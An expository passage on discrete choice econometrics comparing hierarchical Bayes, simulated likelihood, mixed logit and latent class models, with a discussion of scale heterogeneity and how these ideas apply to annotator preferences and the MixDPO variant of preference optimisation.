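In *Hierarchical Bayes Model*, Allenby and Rossi explain that conjoint survey respondents tire after 15 to 20 questions, and that purchase histories with more than 20 observations are rare in most product categories. With so few choices per person, a separate logit for each would often have infinite coefficient estimates, or more coefficients than choices. Rossi and Allenby add that the usual large-sample approximations for choice models may need as many as 1,000 observations per parameter.

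Sawtooth Software, which sells programs for conjoint analysis, cites a 1996 study by Lenk and colleagues as evidence that hierarchical Bayes can estimate each person's coefficients reasonably well even when they outnumber that person's observations. These individual estimates are useful for marketing decisions because, as Allenby and Rossi point out, the customers most likely to switch to a new product have extreme tastes for its features, so a firm gains little from knowing the average customer's tastes.

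### Individual estimates after simulated likelihood

Researchers can also get individual estimates without Bayesian priors. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, first fit a mixed logit by simulated likelihood. They then take draws $\beta_r$ from the fitted population distribution and weight each draw by how well it explains the person's choices:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\beta_n \mid \text{choices}] = \frac{\sum_r \beta_r K_n(\beta_r)}{\sum_r K_n(\beta_r)}.$$

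In the previous section, an annotator picked the longer answer three times out of three, and the four draws of the length coefficient were −1.30, 0.05, 1.10 and 2.15. Their average is 0.5. Weighting each draw by the probability of all three choices under it (0.010, 0.135, 0.422 and 0.719) raises the average to 1.56. A real application needs far more draws, and Revelt and Train used 100,000.

In a test of the method on simulated people with two varying coefficients, each with mean 1 and variance 1, assigning everyone the population mean gave an average error of 0.8. Observing one choice per person among three options reduced the error to about 0.72, ten choices to 0.45, 20 to 0.35 and 50 to 0.25.

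They then applied it to 361 households that had repeatedly chosen among four hypothetical electricity suppliers. They left each household's last choice out of the estimation. For that choice, the model gave the chosen supplier an average probability of 0.35 when it used only the population distribution, and 0.50 when it also used the household's earlier choices. The prediction improved for 260 households and got worse for the other 101. Revelt and Train suggest several reasons for the worse predictions, including that the last question may have involved trade-offs that the earlier ones did not.

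Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, compared this approach with hierarchical Bayes on the same survey. For given values of $b$ and $W$, the two methods use the same distribution for a person's coefficients. Simulated likelihood uses its best estimates of $b$ and $W$, while the Bayesian sampler averages over their posterior.

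| Attribute | Average coefficient, simulated likelihood | Average coefficient, hierarchical Bayes | Correlation across households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −1.044 | −1.120 | 0.975 |
| Contract length | −0.260 | −0.286 | 0.988 |
| Local utility | 2.714 | 2.821 | 0.985 |
| Well-known company | 2.090 | 2.193 | 0.978 |
| Seasonal rates | −10.11 | −10.84 | 0.979 |

The Bayesian coefficients are 4% to 10% larger than those from simulated likelihood, but most of this difference cancels when one coefficient is divided by another. The two methods predicted the same last choice for more than 96% of households. Simulated likelihood was right 72% of the time and Bayes 71%.

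Elshiewy, Zenetti and Boztug (2017), in *Differences Between Classical and Bayesian Estimates for Mixed Logit Models*, repeated the comparison on six more datasets. The two methods again gave similar results, though the results differed more when each person made only one choice. This is expected, because both methods converge on the same $b$ and $W$ as the number of people grows, provided the data identify them and the prior does not rule them out. With few people or one choice each, the prior has more influence.

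When the two methods agree, researchers can choose the more convenient one. Huber and Train note that a full covariance matrix adds little work for the Bayesian sampler but a lot for simulated likelihood, whose search can also get stuck when coefficients are lognormal. Simulated likelihood makes it easier to change the distribution or to give everyone the same value of one coefficient. The Bayesian sampler needs a separate step for a shared coefficient. Setting that coefficient's variance to zero wouldn't work, because the sampler accepts proposals for some people and rejects them for others, so their values would come to differ.

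### Sensitivity to the prior on the covariance matrix

The inverse-Wishart prior makes the third step of the sampler easy, but Akinc and Vandebroek object to several of its properties. With common settings, it gives very little probability to variances near zero, so it biases estimates of small variances upward. A single parameter, $\nu$, controls how tightly the prior constrains all the variances and correlations at once. The prior also associates large variances with correlations near −1 or 1.

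A prior equivalent to seven or ten extra people can matter even in a sample of hundreds, because no one's coefficients are observed directly. In the normal approximation, $N$ people carry as much information about the population variance as $\lambda^2 N$ people whose coefficients were known exactly. When $\lambda = 0.25$, 300 people are equivalent to only about 19.

A worked example in the course chapter *Discrete Choice and Bayesian Methods* illustrates the problem. It simulates 200 consumers who each make 12 choices, and uses an inverse-Wishart prior with seven degrees of freedom and a scale of 7 for each variance. The sampler recovers the population means well, but it estimates the variance of the price coefficient at 0.79 instead of the true 0.40, and that of another coefficient at 0.68 instead of 0.30. The chapter presents this as successfully recovering the differences between consumers.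 The prior probably explains much of the excess, although one chain on one dataset is not enough to determine how much.

Akinc and Vandebroek compared 15 priors on simulated choices by 200 people, who each answered 18 questions. Inverse-Wishart priors with a scale matrix of $\nu$ times the identity did badly when the true variances were 0.25 and well when they were 4. A tighter version did well only if the true variances fell within its narrow range. In almost all cases, though, even a badly chosen prior gave a more accurate covariance matrix than simulated likelihood with 1,000 Halton draws. The choice of prior hardly affected the estimates of individual coefficients, but this may not hold for people who make only two or three choices. In the shrinkage example, doubling the population variance would move the posterior mean from 1.5 to 1.8.

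One better option is to give the standard deviations and the correlations separate priors, which Stan can handle but the standard sampler cannot. Another is Huang and Wand's half-t prior, which lets the data help set the scale matrix, allows standard deviations close to zero, and adds only one easy step to each cycle. *Pólygamma Data Augmentation to address Non-conjugacy in the Bayesian Estimation* (2019) adopts the half-t prior because of Akinc and Vandebroek's results. Akinc and Vandebroek advise refitting the model with other priors, whichever one is chosen. Bierlaire also suggests comparing each parameter's posterior spread with its prior spread. If the two are similar, the estimate comes mostly from the prior.

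### Groups hidden by a normal distribution

Allenby and Rossi say that dozens of studies favour a continuous distribution of tastes over a few uniform groups. In simulations, however, finite mixtures have recovered individual coefficients about equally well. Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004) also point out that the distribution of tastes may have several peaks, while a normal distribution has only one.

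Suppose half of all annotators have a length coefficient of −2 and the other half 2. A normal distribution fitted to this population has mean 0 and variance 4. If each annotator's own estimate also has a sampling variance of 4, each posterior mean is half the annotator's own estimate. An annotator whose own estimate is 2 gets a posterior mean of 1, although no annotator has a coefficient of 1. A histogram of the posterior means has one broad hump, so it does not reveal the two groups.

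With many choices per person, the groups would show up anyway, because each person's own data would outweigh the normal distribution. With few choices, the second level of the model has to change. Rossi, Allenby and McCulloch (2005), in a book also called *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, use mixtures of normals:

$$\beta_n \sim \sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c\, N(b_c, W_c).$$

This is a latent class model in which people in the same class can still have different tastes. The sampler has an extra step that randomly assigns each person to a component, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_c\,\phi(\beta_n \mid b_c, W_c)$. It then updates the shares, and updates each component's mean and covariance from its current members.

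In the example, a mixture with two narrow components would give the annotator an 88% chance of having a coefficient near 2 and a 12% chance of having one near −2. The posterior mean would be about 1.5, which is still a value nobody has, so the probabilities are more useful than the mean. Mixtures also bring back the problems of swapped labels and choosing the number of components.

### Individual means vary less than tastes do

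It is tempting to treat the posterior means as if they were people's actual coefficients, and to count how many fall below zero or above some threshold. Shrinkage makes such counts misleading. The variance of tastes has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\beta_n) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\beta_n \mid \text{choices}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\beta_n \mid \text{choices})\big].$$

The posterior means show only the first part of the variance in people's coefficients. In the shrinkage example, when everyone has made eight choices, that part is 0.125 out of a total variance of 0.5. With a population mean of 1.0, 7.9% of people have a negative coefficient, but only 0.2% have a negative posterior mean. Revelt and Train's households had made more choices, so the gap was smaller. Their individual means for contract length had a standard deviation of 0.318, compared with an estimated 0.379 in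 the population.

The researcher can fix this by counting the people whose drawn coefficient is negative in each cycle of the sampler, then averaging those counts over cycles. The draws include the uncertainty about each person, so they have the right spread if the model is correct.

Adding the second part back also provides a check on the model. If the model is right, the average of everyone's posterior distributions should match the estimated population distribution. Revelt and Train found a close match when they held the population parameters at their best estimates. When they allowed for uncertainty in those parameters, the individual estimates for time-of-day and seasonal rates no longer matched the assumed normal distribution. Their averages moved towards those of a lognormal model, which fitted the data better. Revelt and Train could not explain why the mismatch appeared only when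 they allowed for this uncertainty.

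## Separating differences in taste from differences in consistency

Suppose one traveller has coefficients of −0.10 on minutes and −0.20 on dollars, and another has −0.05 and −0.10. Both would pay up to 50 cents to save a minute. If a trip is 20 minutes faster than the alternative and costs $2 more, the first traveller takes it 83% of the time and the second 69%. The second traveller makes the same trade-off between time and money but chooses less consistently.

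A logit coefficient is the product of a taste and the scale $\mu$, so the second traveller's coefficients have two possible explanations. Either this traveller cares half as much about both time and money, or cares just as much but has a random error twice as large. Hess and Train explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (2017) that the error includes everything that affects the choice but is missing from the model. Even a careful traveller who cares a lot about comfort will therefore look inconsistent if the researcher recorded only time and cost.

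A latent class model gives each class its own coefficients, so it may put these travellers in two classes. The ratio of the time coefficient to the cost coefficient would be the same in both classes, even though the time coefficients alone would suggest that one class cares twice as much about time. With seven attributes, the extra class also needs seven new coefficients to describe a difference that a single scale factor could capture.

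### Comparing groups the researcher already knows

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test in 1993 for comparing two known groups, such as commuters and tourists, who respond to the same $K$ attributes:

1. Fit a separate logit to each group and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit one set of coefficients to both groups, but multiply all of them by a scale factor $\mu_B$ for the second group.
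3. Take twice the difference in log-likelihood and compare it with a chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. A large value means that the groups differ in more than scale.
4. If the value is small, refit with $\mu_B = 1$. Twice the resulting drop in log-likelihood, with one degree of freedom, tests whether the scales differ.

Step 3 can miss real differences in taste when one group's choices are noisy. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two groups of 5,000 people who each chose once among three options with four attributes. The first group responded to all four attributes, and the second ignored two of them. The test statistic was 0.02, far below the critical value of 7.81, and the second group's scale factor was 0.32. An analyst would conclude that both groups had the same tastes and that the second was about a third as consistent. The second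 group's coefficients on the ignored attributes were 0.03 and −0.04. These values are what a scale factor of 0.32 predicts, and the data were too noisy to distinguish them from zero.

Davis and colleagues also used a real survey in which 318 people chose among ways to compensate for damage to marine wildlife. They separated out 68 people who seemed to have answered at random. The test did not reject the hypothesis that this group had the same tastes as everyone else (statistic 8.34, critical value 9.49), but the group's estimated scale factor was practically zero. Multiplying any coefficients by zero produces random choices, so a group that answers at random can pass this test whatever the other group's tastes are.

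### The generalised multinomial logit

Usually the researcher does not know in advance who chooses consistently. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, therefore let the scale vary randomly over people. Person $n$'s coefficients are

$$\beta_n = \mu_n b + \left[\gamma + \mu_n(1-\gamma)\right]\eta_n, \qquad \mu_n = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\tau^2}{2} + \tau\zeta_n\right).$$

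Here $b$ contains the average tastes, $\eta_n$ is the person's normally distributed deviation from them, and $\zeta_n$ is a standard normal variable. The scale $\mu_n$ is lognormal with mean 1, and $\tau$ controls how much it varies.

If $\tau = 0$, everyone has the same scale and the model is a mixed logit with normal coefficients. If everyone's $\eta_n$ is zero, people differ only in scale, as the two travellers do, and the model is the scaled logit. The parameter $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, the scale multiplies both average tastes and personal deviations, so $\beta_n = \mu_n(b + \eta_n)$. At $\gamma = 1$, it multiplies only the average.

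Fiebig and colleagues compared the models on ten surveys about choices such as medical tests, mobile phones, holidays and pizza. Judged by BIC, a model with random scale beat the mixed logit in all ten. The generalised model did best in seven and the scaled logit in three. The generalised model was better at describing people who nearly always decide on a single attribute and people who choose almost at random. A normal distribution has thin tails, so it allows for few people of either kind.

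In surveys with a constant for each option, Fiebig and colleagues did not apply the scale to the constants. When they did, the estimate of $\tau$ often became very large, because some people always chose the same option and a huge scale could account for them. Hess and Train object that a true difference in scale affects every part of utility, so a model that does not scale the constants describes something other than a difference in scale.

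### Why choices do not identify the scale

Hess and Rose argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012) that searching for a separate random scale was misguided, because choices depend only on the products $\theta_n = \mu_n\beta_n$ of scale $\mu_n$ and taste coefficients $\beta_n$. A mixed logit with correlated coefficients already estimates the distribution of these products, including any variation that comes from scale.

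Lognormal coefficients show the problem most clearly. Write $T$ and $C$ for the sizes of a person's time and cost coefficients before scaling. If the scale is independent of both and its logarithm has variance $\tau^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln \theta_T) = \mathrm{Var}(\ln T) + \tau^2,$$
$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln \theta_C) = \mathrm{Var}(\ln C) + \tau^2,$$
$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ln \theta_T, \ln \theta_C) = \mathrm{Cov}(\ln T, \ln C) + \tau^2.$$

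The data can determine the three quantities on the left, but the right side has four unknowns. Lowering $\tau^2$ by some amount and raising the other three unknowns by the same amount leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Hess and Rose showed this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 Danes between a faster route and a cheaper one. The variances and covariances below follow from their estimates.

| Model | $\tau$ | Variance, log time coefficient | Variance, log cost coefficient | Covariance | Log-likelihood |
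|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated tastes, fixed scale | 0 | 3.56 | 5.39 | 3.28 | −9,326.70 |
| Independent tastes, random scale | 1.86 | 3.61 | 5.61 | 3.44 | −9,326.45 |
| Correlated tastes, random scale | 0.12 | 3.63 | 5.63 | 3.45 | −9,323.86 |

The last two models imply almost the same distribution of coefficients, even though all the covariance comes from scale in one and almost none of it does in the other. Hess and Rose attribute the small differences in fit to simulation error.

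Adding a random scale to normal coefficients improves the fit because the product of a normal and a lognormal variable has a skewed distribution with fat tails. In the Danish data, adding a random scale to correlated normal coefficients raised the log-likelihood by 307. Replacing the normals with correlated lognormals, without a random scale, raised it by 327 with no extra parameter. So the improvement from a random scale isn't evidence that people differed in consistency. Fiebig and colleagues had themselves said in a footnote that random coefficients and random scale are just different ways of specifying how coefficients vary.

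Coefficients can be correlated for many reasons. Hess and Train give the example of buyers of efficient appliances, whose coefficients on rebates and on cheap loans have a correlation of 0.3. Some buyers may like any financial incentive, which raises the correlation. Others may dislike borrowing and want a rebate instead, which lowers it. Differences in scale would also raise it. The estimate combines all three effects, and researchers cannot tell from the choices how much each contributes.

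With more than two coefficients, the data can provide evidence against scale as the only cause of the correlations. If the coefficients are lognormal and only scale links them, the covariances between their logarithms must all equal $\tau^2$. With ten coefficients, for example, a researcher can test whether all 45 covariances are equal. If the test does not reject equality, other causes could still have produced the pattern, or the sample could be too small to detect differences. In Keane and Wasi's 2013 comparison, which includes the generalised model, the best-fitting restrictions on the correlations differed between datasets.

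Predicting choices and estimating willingness to pay depend only on the distribution of $\theta_n$, whether its variation comes from differences in taste or in consistency. For those purposes, Hess and Train recommend a mixed logit with a full covariance matrix. The cause of the variation does matter for averaging utilities across people, which requires a unit of utility to mean the same for everyone.

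### Scale-adjusted latent classes

Jay Magidson and Jeroen Vermunt proposed a discrete version of random scale in 2005. Each person belongs to a taste class $c$ and a scale class $d$, and the probability of the person's choices is

$$P_n = \sum_c \sum_d \pi_{cd} \prod_t L_{nt}(\mu_d\,\beta_c), \qquad \mu_1 = 1.$$

The two travellers would then share a taste class but belong to different scale classes. Magidson (2018) argues for this model because, in ordinary latent class models, BIC often keeps falling as classes are added. This leaves too many segments to interpret, some of which may differ mainly in scale.

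The scale-adjusted model also needs fewer parameters. With seven attributes, two taste classes and two scale classes need 18, while four ordinary classes need 31. Hess and Train note that the scale-adjusted model is a restricted version of the ordinary one, in which some classes' coefficients must be multiples of others'. The four ordinary classes can fit at least as well, so a researcher can check how much the restriction worsens the fit. If the fit is only slightly worse, the coefficients are close to proportional, but this does not show whether one group feels less strongly or has larger errors.

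These models must be interpreted carefully because programs usually print the coefficients for only one scale class. Davis and colleagues fitted such a model to a survey of 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations, who picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing areas. Three of the six coefficients were significant for the more consistent class, but it contained only 25% of respondents. The other 75% had a scale factor of 0.017, and after rescaling the coefficients for them, only the rejection of one reason remained significant. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting rescaled coefficients for every scale class. They also print the same log-likelihood, −855.25, for this model and for a simpler one without scale classes. Unless that is a misprint, the second scale class did not improve the fit.

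### People who answer at random or ignore an attribute

A researcher who suspects that some people answer at random can add a class whose coefficients are all fixed at zero, which adds only one parameter, the share of the class. A person in this class chooses each of $J$ options with probability $1/J$, so $K_n = J^{-T}$ after $T$ choices. A class for people who ignore cost can have a cost coefficient of zero and share its other coefficients with the rest of the sample. Willingness to pay is not defined for its members, and including their zeros in the average cost coefficient makes the population look less sensitive to price than the people who considered price are.

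Identifying annotators who answer at random takes many comparisons. Suppose 10% of annotators answer at random, while the rest pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. An annotator who picked the better answer in five of ten comparisons has only a 51% chance of belonging to the random class.

The estimates look different in each case, and certain comparisons help to tell the cases apart.

| Behaviour | Coefficients | A comparison that helps |
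|---|---|---|
| Low consistency | All smaller by the same factor | One option is far better overall: the person usually picks it |
| Random answers | All near zero | One option is far better overall: the person picks it half the time |
| Ignoring one attribute | One is zero, the others normal | Options differ greatly in that attribute alone: the person splits evenly |
| Weak taste for one attribute | One is small, the others normal | Options differ greatly in that attribute alone: the person usually picks the better one |

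Low consistency and weak tastes for everything both shrink all the coefficients, so the researcher needs information beyond the choices to distinguish them. Repeating questions does not help, because both kinds of people change their answers. Response times can help if the researcher has a model of how people decide. Hess and Rose also mention models that combine choices with separate measures of how engaged each respondent was.

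A model can also let scale depend on something that should affect attention but not tastes. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, used differences in scale to test whether people tire over a series of choices. If all of a person's coefficients shrink by the same factor during an hour of questions, fatigue is a more plausible explanation than losing interest in every attribute at once.

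Personal characteristics are less reliable for this purpose, because they may also be related to tastes. In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Greene analyses simulated choices of shoes by 400 people from three latent taste classes. When he fitted a model with one set of tastes and let the error variance depend on age and sex, both had significant effects. Adding them raised the log-likelihood by 22 points with three extra parameters. An analyst who did not know how the data were generated might have concluded that some age groups chose less carefully.

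### Careless annotators

Careless or tired annotators can make a strong preference look weak. Suppose the utility difference between two answers is 2 for attentive annotators, so they pick the better one 88% of the time. If half the annotators answer at random, the better answer wins only 69% of comparisons, and a reward model estimates a difference of 0.8. An attentive population with weaker preferences would produce the same win rate.

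Easy comparisons separate these two populations. If the utility difference were three times as large, as it might be between a correct answer and an irrelevant one, the attentive population with weak preferences would pick the better answer 92% of the time. The half-careless population would pick it 75% of the time, and an even easier pair would not raise that figure. A project that includes a few such pairs can therefore estimate the share of random answers, but it cannot detect annotators who pay attention only when a comparison is easy.

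### MixDPO

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring random scale into the training of language models. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each comparison, let $y_w$ be the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The implied difference in reward is

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

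where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and $x$ is the prompt. Ordinary DPO minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(\mu\,\Delta r)$ with a fixed $\mu$, here 0.1. MixDPO gives $\mu$ a distribution $p$ and minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p}\big[\sigma(\mu\,\Delta r)\big]\Big].$$

Training adjusts the language model and the parameters of $p$ together. Imai and colleagues tried a lognormal distribution, simulated with 16 draws per update, and a gamma distribution, for which the inner average has a formula. Training took 2% longer with the lognormal and 10% longer with the gamma.

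They trained two small models on three datasets. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators and includes prompts about values and controversial topics. Community Alignment covers several cultures, though they used only its English part. Anthropic HH has about 115 annotators and concerns helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

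| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

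The main result is the gamma version's gain of 11.2 points on PRISM with Pythia. The same version lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. The lognormal version never did worse than DPO in this table, but only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant.

The appendix reports different figures for the same settings, without explaining why. There, the win rate on PRISM with Pythia is 58.7% for DPO and 64.0% for the gamma version, a gain of only 5.3 points. A lognormal with fixed parameters has a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 61.0% for the learned lognormal at the main setting, so learning how much preference strength varies did not help in that case.

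Some of the gains may come from greater tolerance of wrong labels. When the model strongly favours the answer the annotator rejected, the ordinary DPO loss grows in proportion to the size of $\Delta r$. With a gamma distribution, the loss grows only with the logarithm of that size, so a careless label has less influence on training. This would help even if all attentive annotators had equally strong preferences.

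MixDPO cannot distinguish differences in taste from differences in strength of preference, because all annotators share one reward and $\mu$ is always positive. Annotators can therefore differ in how reliably they choose the better answer, but not in which answer they consider better. If half of them preferred longer answers and half preferred shorter ones, they would still look indifferent to length. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, not disagreement over what quality is.

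The objective also averages over $\mu$ separately for each comparison and does not use annotators' identities. The inner average is therefore a function of $\Delta r$ alone, so MixDPO in effect replaces the logistic curve with one whose shape it learns. Imai and colleagues interpret the learned variance of $\mu$ as a measure of how much preferences vary within a dataset, and find it lowest on Anthropic HH. But the mean of $\mu$ was lower there too. Because only the product $\mu\,\Delta r$ affects the fit, halving every $\mu$ and doubling every reward difference would cut the variance to a quarter without changing any predicted choice. The standard deviation divided by the mean would be a better measure, since this rescaling does not change it.

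A developer with annotator identifiers could draw $\mu$ once per annotator and apply it to all of that person's comparisons, as a mixed logit does. This would use the information in repeated choices, but a shared reward could still distort the results. When Hess and Rose allowed the Danish travellers to differ only in scale, the log-likelihood rose by 1,121 points over a plain logit, while the estimated value of an hour fell from 38 kroner to 9. Letting tastes vary as well raised the log-likelihood by more than 900 additional points.

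## Choosing between classes and a continuous distribution

Latent class and mixed logit models both explain why one person's choices resemble each other. With the usual distributions, neither model is a special case of the other, so researchers can't use a likelihood ratio test to choose between them. Researchers have compared the models on surveys and purchase records, where nobody knows people's true tastes, and on simulated data, where the result depends on the kind of population simulated.

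### The New Zealand drivers

Greene and Hensher fitted both models to data from 274 drivers, who each chose 16 times among a two-lane road, a four-lane road and a four-lane road with a grass median. The BIC values below are calculated from their log-likelihoods.

| | Logit | Mixed logit | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −4,095.2 | −3,594.6 | −3,532.9 |
| Parameters | 7 | 7 | 23 |
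| BIC, counting 274 people | 8,230 | 7,229 | **7,195** |
| BIC, counting 4,384 choices | 8,249 | **7,248** | 7,259 |
| Value of an hour on the two-lane road | NZ$2.52 | NZ$7.36 | NZ$3.58 |
| Change in the two-lane road's share if it takes 50% longer | −4.6 points | −9.3 points | −3.0 points |

The mixed logit has no more parameters than the plain logit because Greene and Hensher did not estimate the spread of tastes. They gave each of the three travel time coefficients (one per type of road) a triangular distribution from zero to twice its mean, so the mean also determines the spread. The "standard deviation" they list for each coefficient therefore always equals the size of its mean.

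The three-class model has 16 more parameters and reduces $-2\,LL$ by 123. The BIC penalty for those parameters is 90 if the sample size is the number of people and 134 if it is the number of choices, so which model has the lower BIC depends on how sample size is defined.

The comparison also gave the latent class model an advantage, because its classes can differ in all seven coefficients, while the mixed logit lets only the three time coefficients vary. Much of the difference between the classes is in the other coefficients. The constant for the four-lane road with a median is 3.07 in one class and −0.29 in another, so some drivers strongly prefer that road whatever the travel time. A mixed logit with random constants might have fitted better than either model.

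The restriction may also explain the mixed logit's high value of time, NZ$7.36. This is more than twice the latent class average of NZ$3.58, which weights the three classes' values (NZ$3.39, NZ$7.33 and NZ$1.26) by their shares. The mixed logit's time coefficient for the two-lane road is 4.3 times as large as the plain logit's, but its cost coefficient is only 1.5 times as large. If drivers differ in how much they like each type of road, this mixed logit can represent the difference only through the time coefficients, and it cannot widen their spread without raising their means.

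The two models also differ in their predictions for individual drivers. Across the choices, one model's predicted probabilities explain 78% of the variance in the other's for the four-lane road without a median, but only 36% for the two-lane road. Greene and Hensher found stronger statistical support for the latent class model but did not declare either model better.

### Simulated people

*Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (Andrews, Ansari and Currim, 2002) compared classes with hierarchical Bayes on simulated consumers whose true tastes were known. These consumers rated products instead of choosing among them, so the models were regressions rather than logits. A rating carries more information than a choice, so the results may not transfer to data with only a few choices per person.

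Each dataset had 150 consumers who rated 18 or 27 products with six attributes. The consumers' tastes came from one, two or three components, each with its own average tastes and some variation around them. Andrews and colleagues varied the sizes of the components, the distance between them, the shape and amount of variation within each, and the noise in the ratings. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in individual coefficients. The hierarchical Bayes column shows the version with a fat-tailed Student t distribution, which performed almost the same as the normal.

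| True components | Latent classes | Hierarchical Bayes | Separate regression for each person | One regression for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.214 | 0.463 | 0.274 |
| 2 | 0.283 | 0.293 | 0.756 | 1.042 |
| 3 | 0.310 | 0.357 | 0.813 | 1.227 |

The errors averaged 0.297 for classes and 0.325 for hierarchical Bayes over the datasets with two or three components. Andrews and colleagues treat the methods as equally accurate, but the difference was just below the 0.030 needed for significance, and classes were significantly better on the datasets with three components. The two methods predicted ratings of new products about equally well.

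Separate regressions fitted the data best but had more than twice the error of either of the other methods. When noise made up 35% of the variance in ratings, a correct model could explain only 65%, yet the separate regressions explained 81%. They estimated 13 coefficients from as few as 18 ratings, so they fitted much of the noise.

The good result for classes depends on how Andrews and colleagues built the populations, which were nearly sets of uniform classes. Within a component, coefficients had a variance of only 0.05 or 0.10 (a standard deviation of 0.22 or 0.32), while the standard deviation over all consumers was about 1.13. Giving each consumer the exact average coefficients of their component would therefore produce an error of 0.22 or 0.32, and the latent class model came close to this, with 0.26 and 0.33. When there was only one component, the latent class model's individual estimates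 were hardly better than giving everyone the same coefficients, while hierarchical Bayes reduced the error by about a fifth.

Noise affected hierarchical Bayes more than latent classes. When noise rose from 5% to 35% of the variance, the error of the normal version of hierarchical Bayes rose from 0.24 to 0.41, while that of the latent class model rose from 0.28 to 0.31. Andrews and colleagues could not explain this, but shrinkage probably does. A single normal distribution that covers several distant groups has a large variance, so it barely pulls a noisy individual estimate towards the overall mean. A latent class model pulls the same estimate towards the centre of the nearest group.

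In *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models with Discrete Versus Continuous Representations of Heterogeneity* (2002), Andrews, Ainslie and Currim ran a similar simulation with choices that resembled supermarket scanner data. Discrete and continuous models again recovered households' coefficients and predicted new choices about equally well, except that the continuous models did very poorly when each household made few purchases. This is surprising, because a continuous model should fall back on the population mean when it has little data on a household. The models may have estimated the population distribution itself badly.

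### Why a smooth spread looks like classes

Andrews, Ansari and Currim used BIC to choose the number of classes. The number chosen matched the true number of components in 95 of the 144 datasets and was never too low.

| True components | Datasets | Correct number | Too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 64 | 42 | 22 |
| 3 | 64 | 49 | 15 |

In the 16 datasets with one component, tastes followed a continuous distribution with a single peak, but using BIC to choose the number of classes gave at least two in 12 datasets and three or more in seven of those.

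This happens because everyone in a latent class has the same tastes, so the model can represent a spread of tastes only by adding classes. If tastes follow a normal distribution, replacing each person's taste with the nearest of two well-placed points captures 64% of the variance, while three points capture 81% and four capture 88%. Each extra class therefore improves the fit, even though the population contains no groups.

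The size of the improvement determines how many classes BIC accepts. Suppose people differ in one coefficient, which follows a normal distribution with variance $v$, and that each person's own choices give an estimate of it with sampling variance $s^2$. A one-class model attributes all the variation in these estimates to sampling. Compared with the true model, its log-likelihood per person is lower on average by

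$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{v}{s^2} - \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{v}{s^2}\right)\right],$$

which is 0.153 when $v = s^2$. The table compares this shortfall with that of the best models with two and three classes.

| Classes | Shortfall per person | Total, 300 people | Total, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.153 | 46 | 153 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 1 |

An extra class adds one coefficient and one share, so BIC favors it if it raises the log-likelihood by more than $\ln N$, which is 5.7 for 300 people and 6.9 for 1,000. With 300 people, the second class raises the log-likelihood by 43 and the third by less than 3, so BIC selects two classes. With 1,000, the third class raises it by about 9, so BIC selects three. More choices per person have a similar effect to more people because they reduce $s^2$.

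Andrews and colleagues do not think the extra classes are necessarily a mistake, since the model may need them to represent variation within components. That view is reasonable if the aim is to approximate a distribution, but the same output does not show that the market contains three kinds of customer.

### The limit on individual estimates from classes

A latent class model can also estimate the tastes of a particular person, by averaging the class coefficients with the person's membership probabilities as weights:

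$$\hat\beta_n = \sum_c h_{nc}\,\hat\beta_c.$$

An annotator's estimate is a weighted average of the class coefficients, so it cannot lie outside their range. If the classes have length coefficients of −1 and 2, an annotator whose true coefficient is 4 gets an estimate of at most 2, even after a thousand comparisons. Hierarchical Bayes also shrinks this annotator's estimate toward the population mean, but shrinks it less as the annotator makes more choices.

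In Andrews and colleagues' simulations, individual coefficients had an average range of 3.24. The hierarchical Bayes estimates had a range of 2.91, and the latent class estimates had a range of 2.00. The latent class estimates still had a low average error because few people were near the extremes.

With several attributes, the limit also affects combinations of tastes. All individual estimates from a two-class model lie on the straight line between the two classes. Take the earlier example in which one class has coefficients of 2 on accuracy and −1 on length, and the other has 0 on accuracy and 1 on length. Any individual estimate then satisfies

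$$\hat\beta_{\text{accuracy}} = 1 - \hat\beta_{\text{length}}.$$

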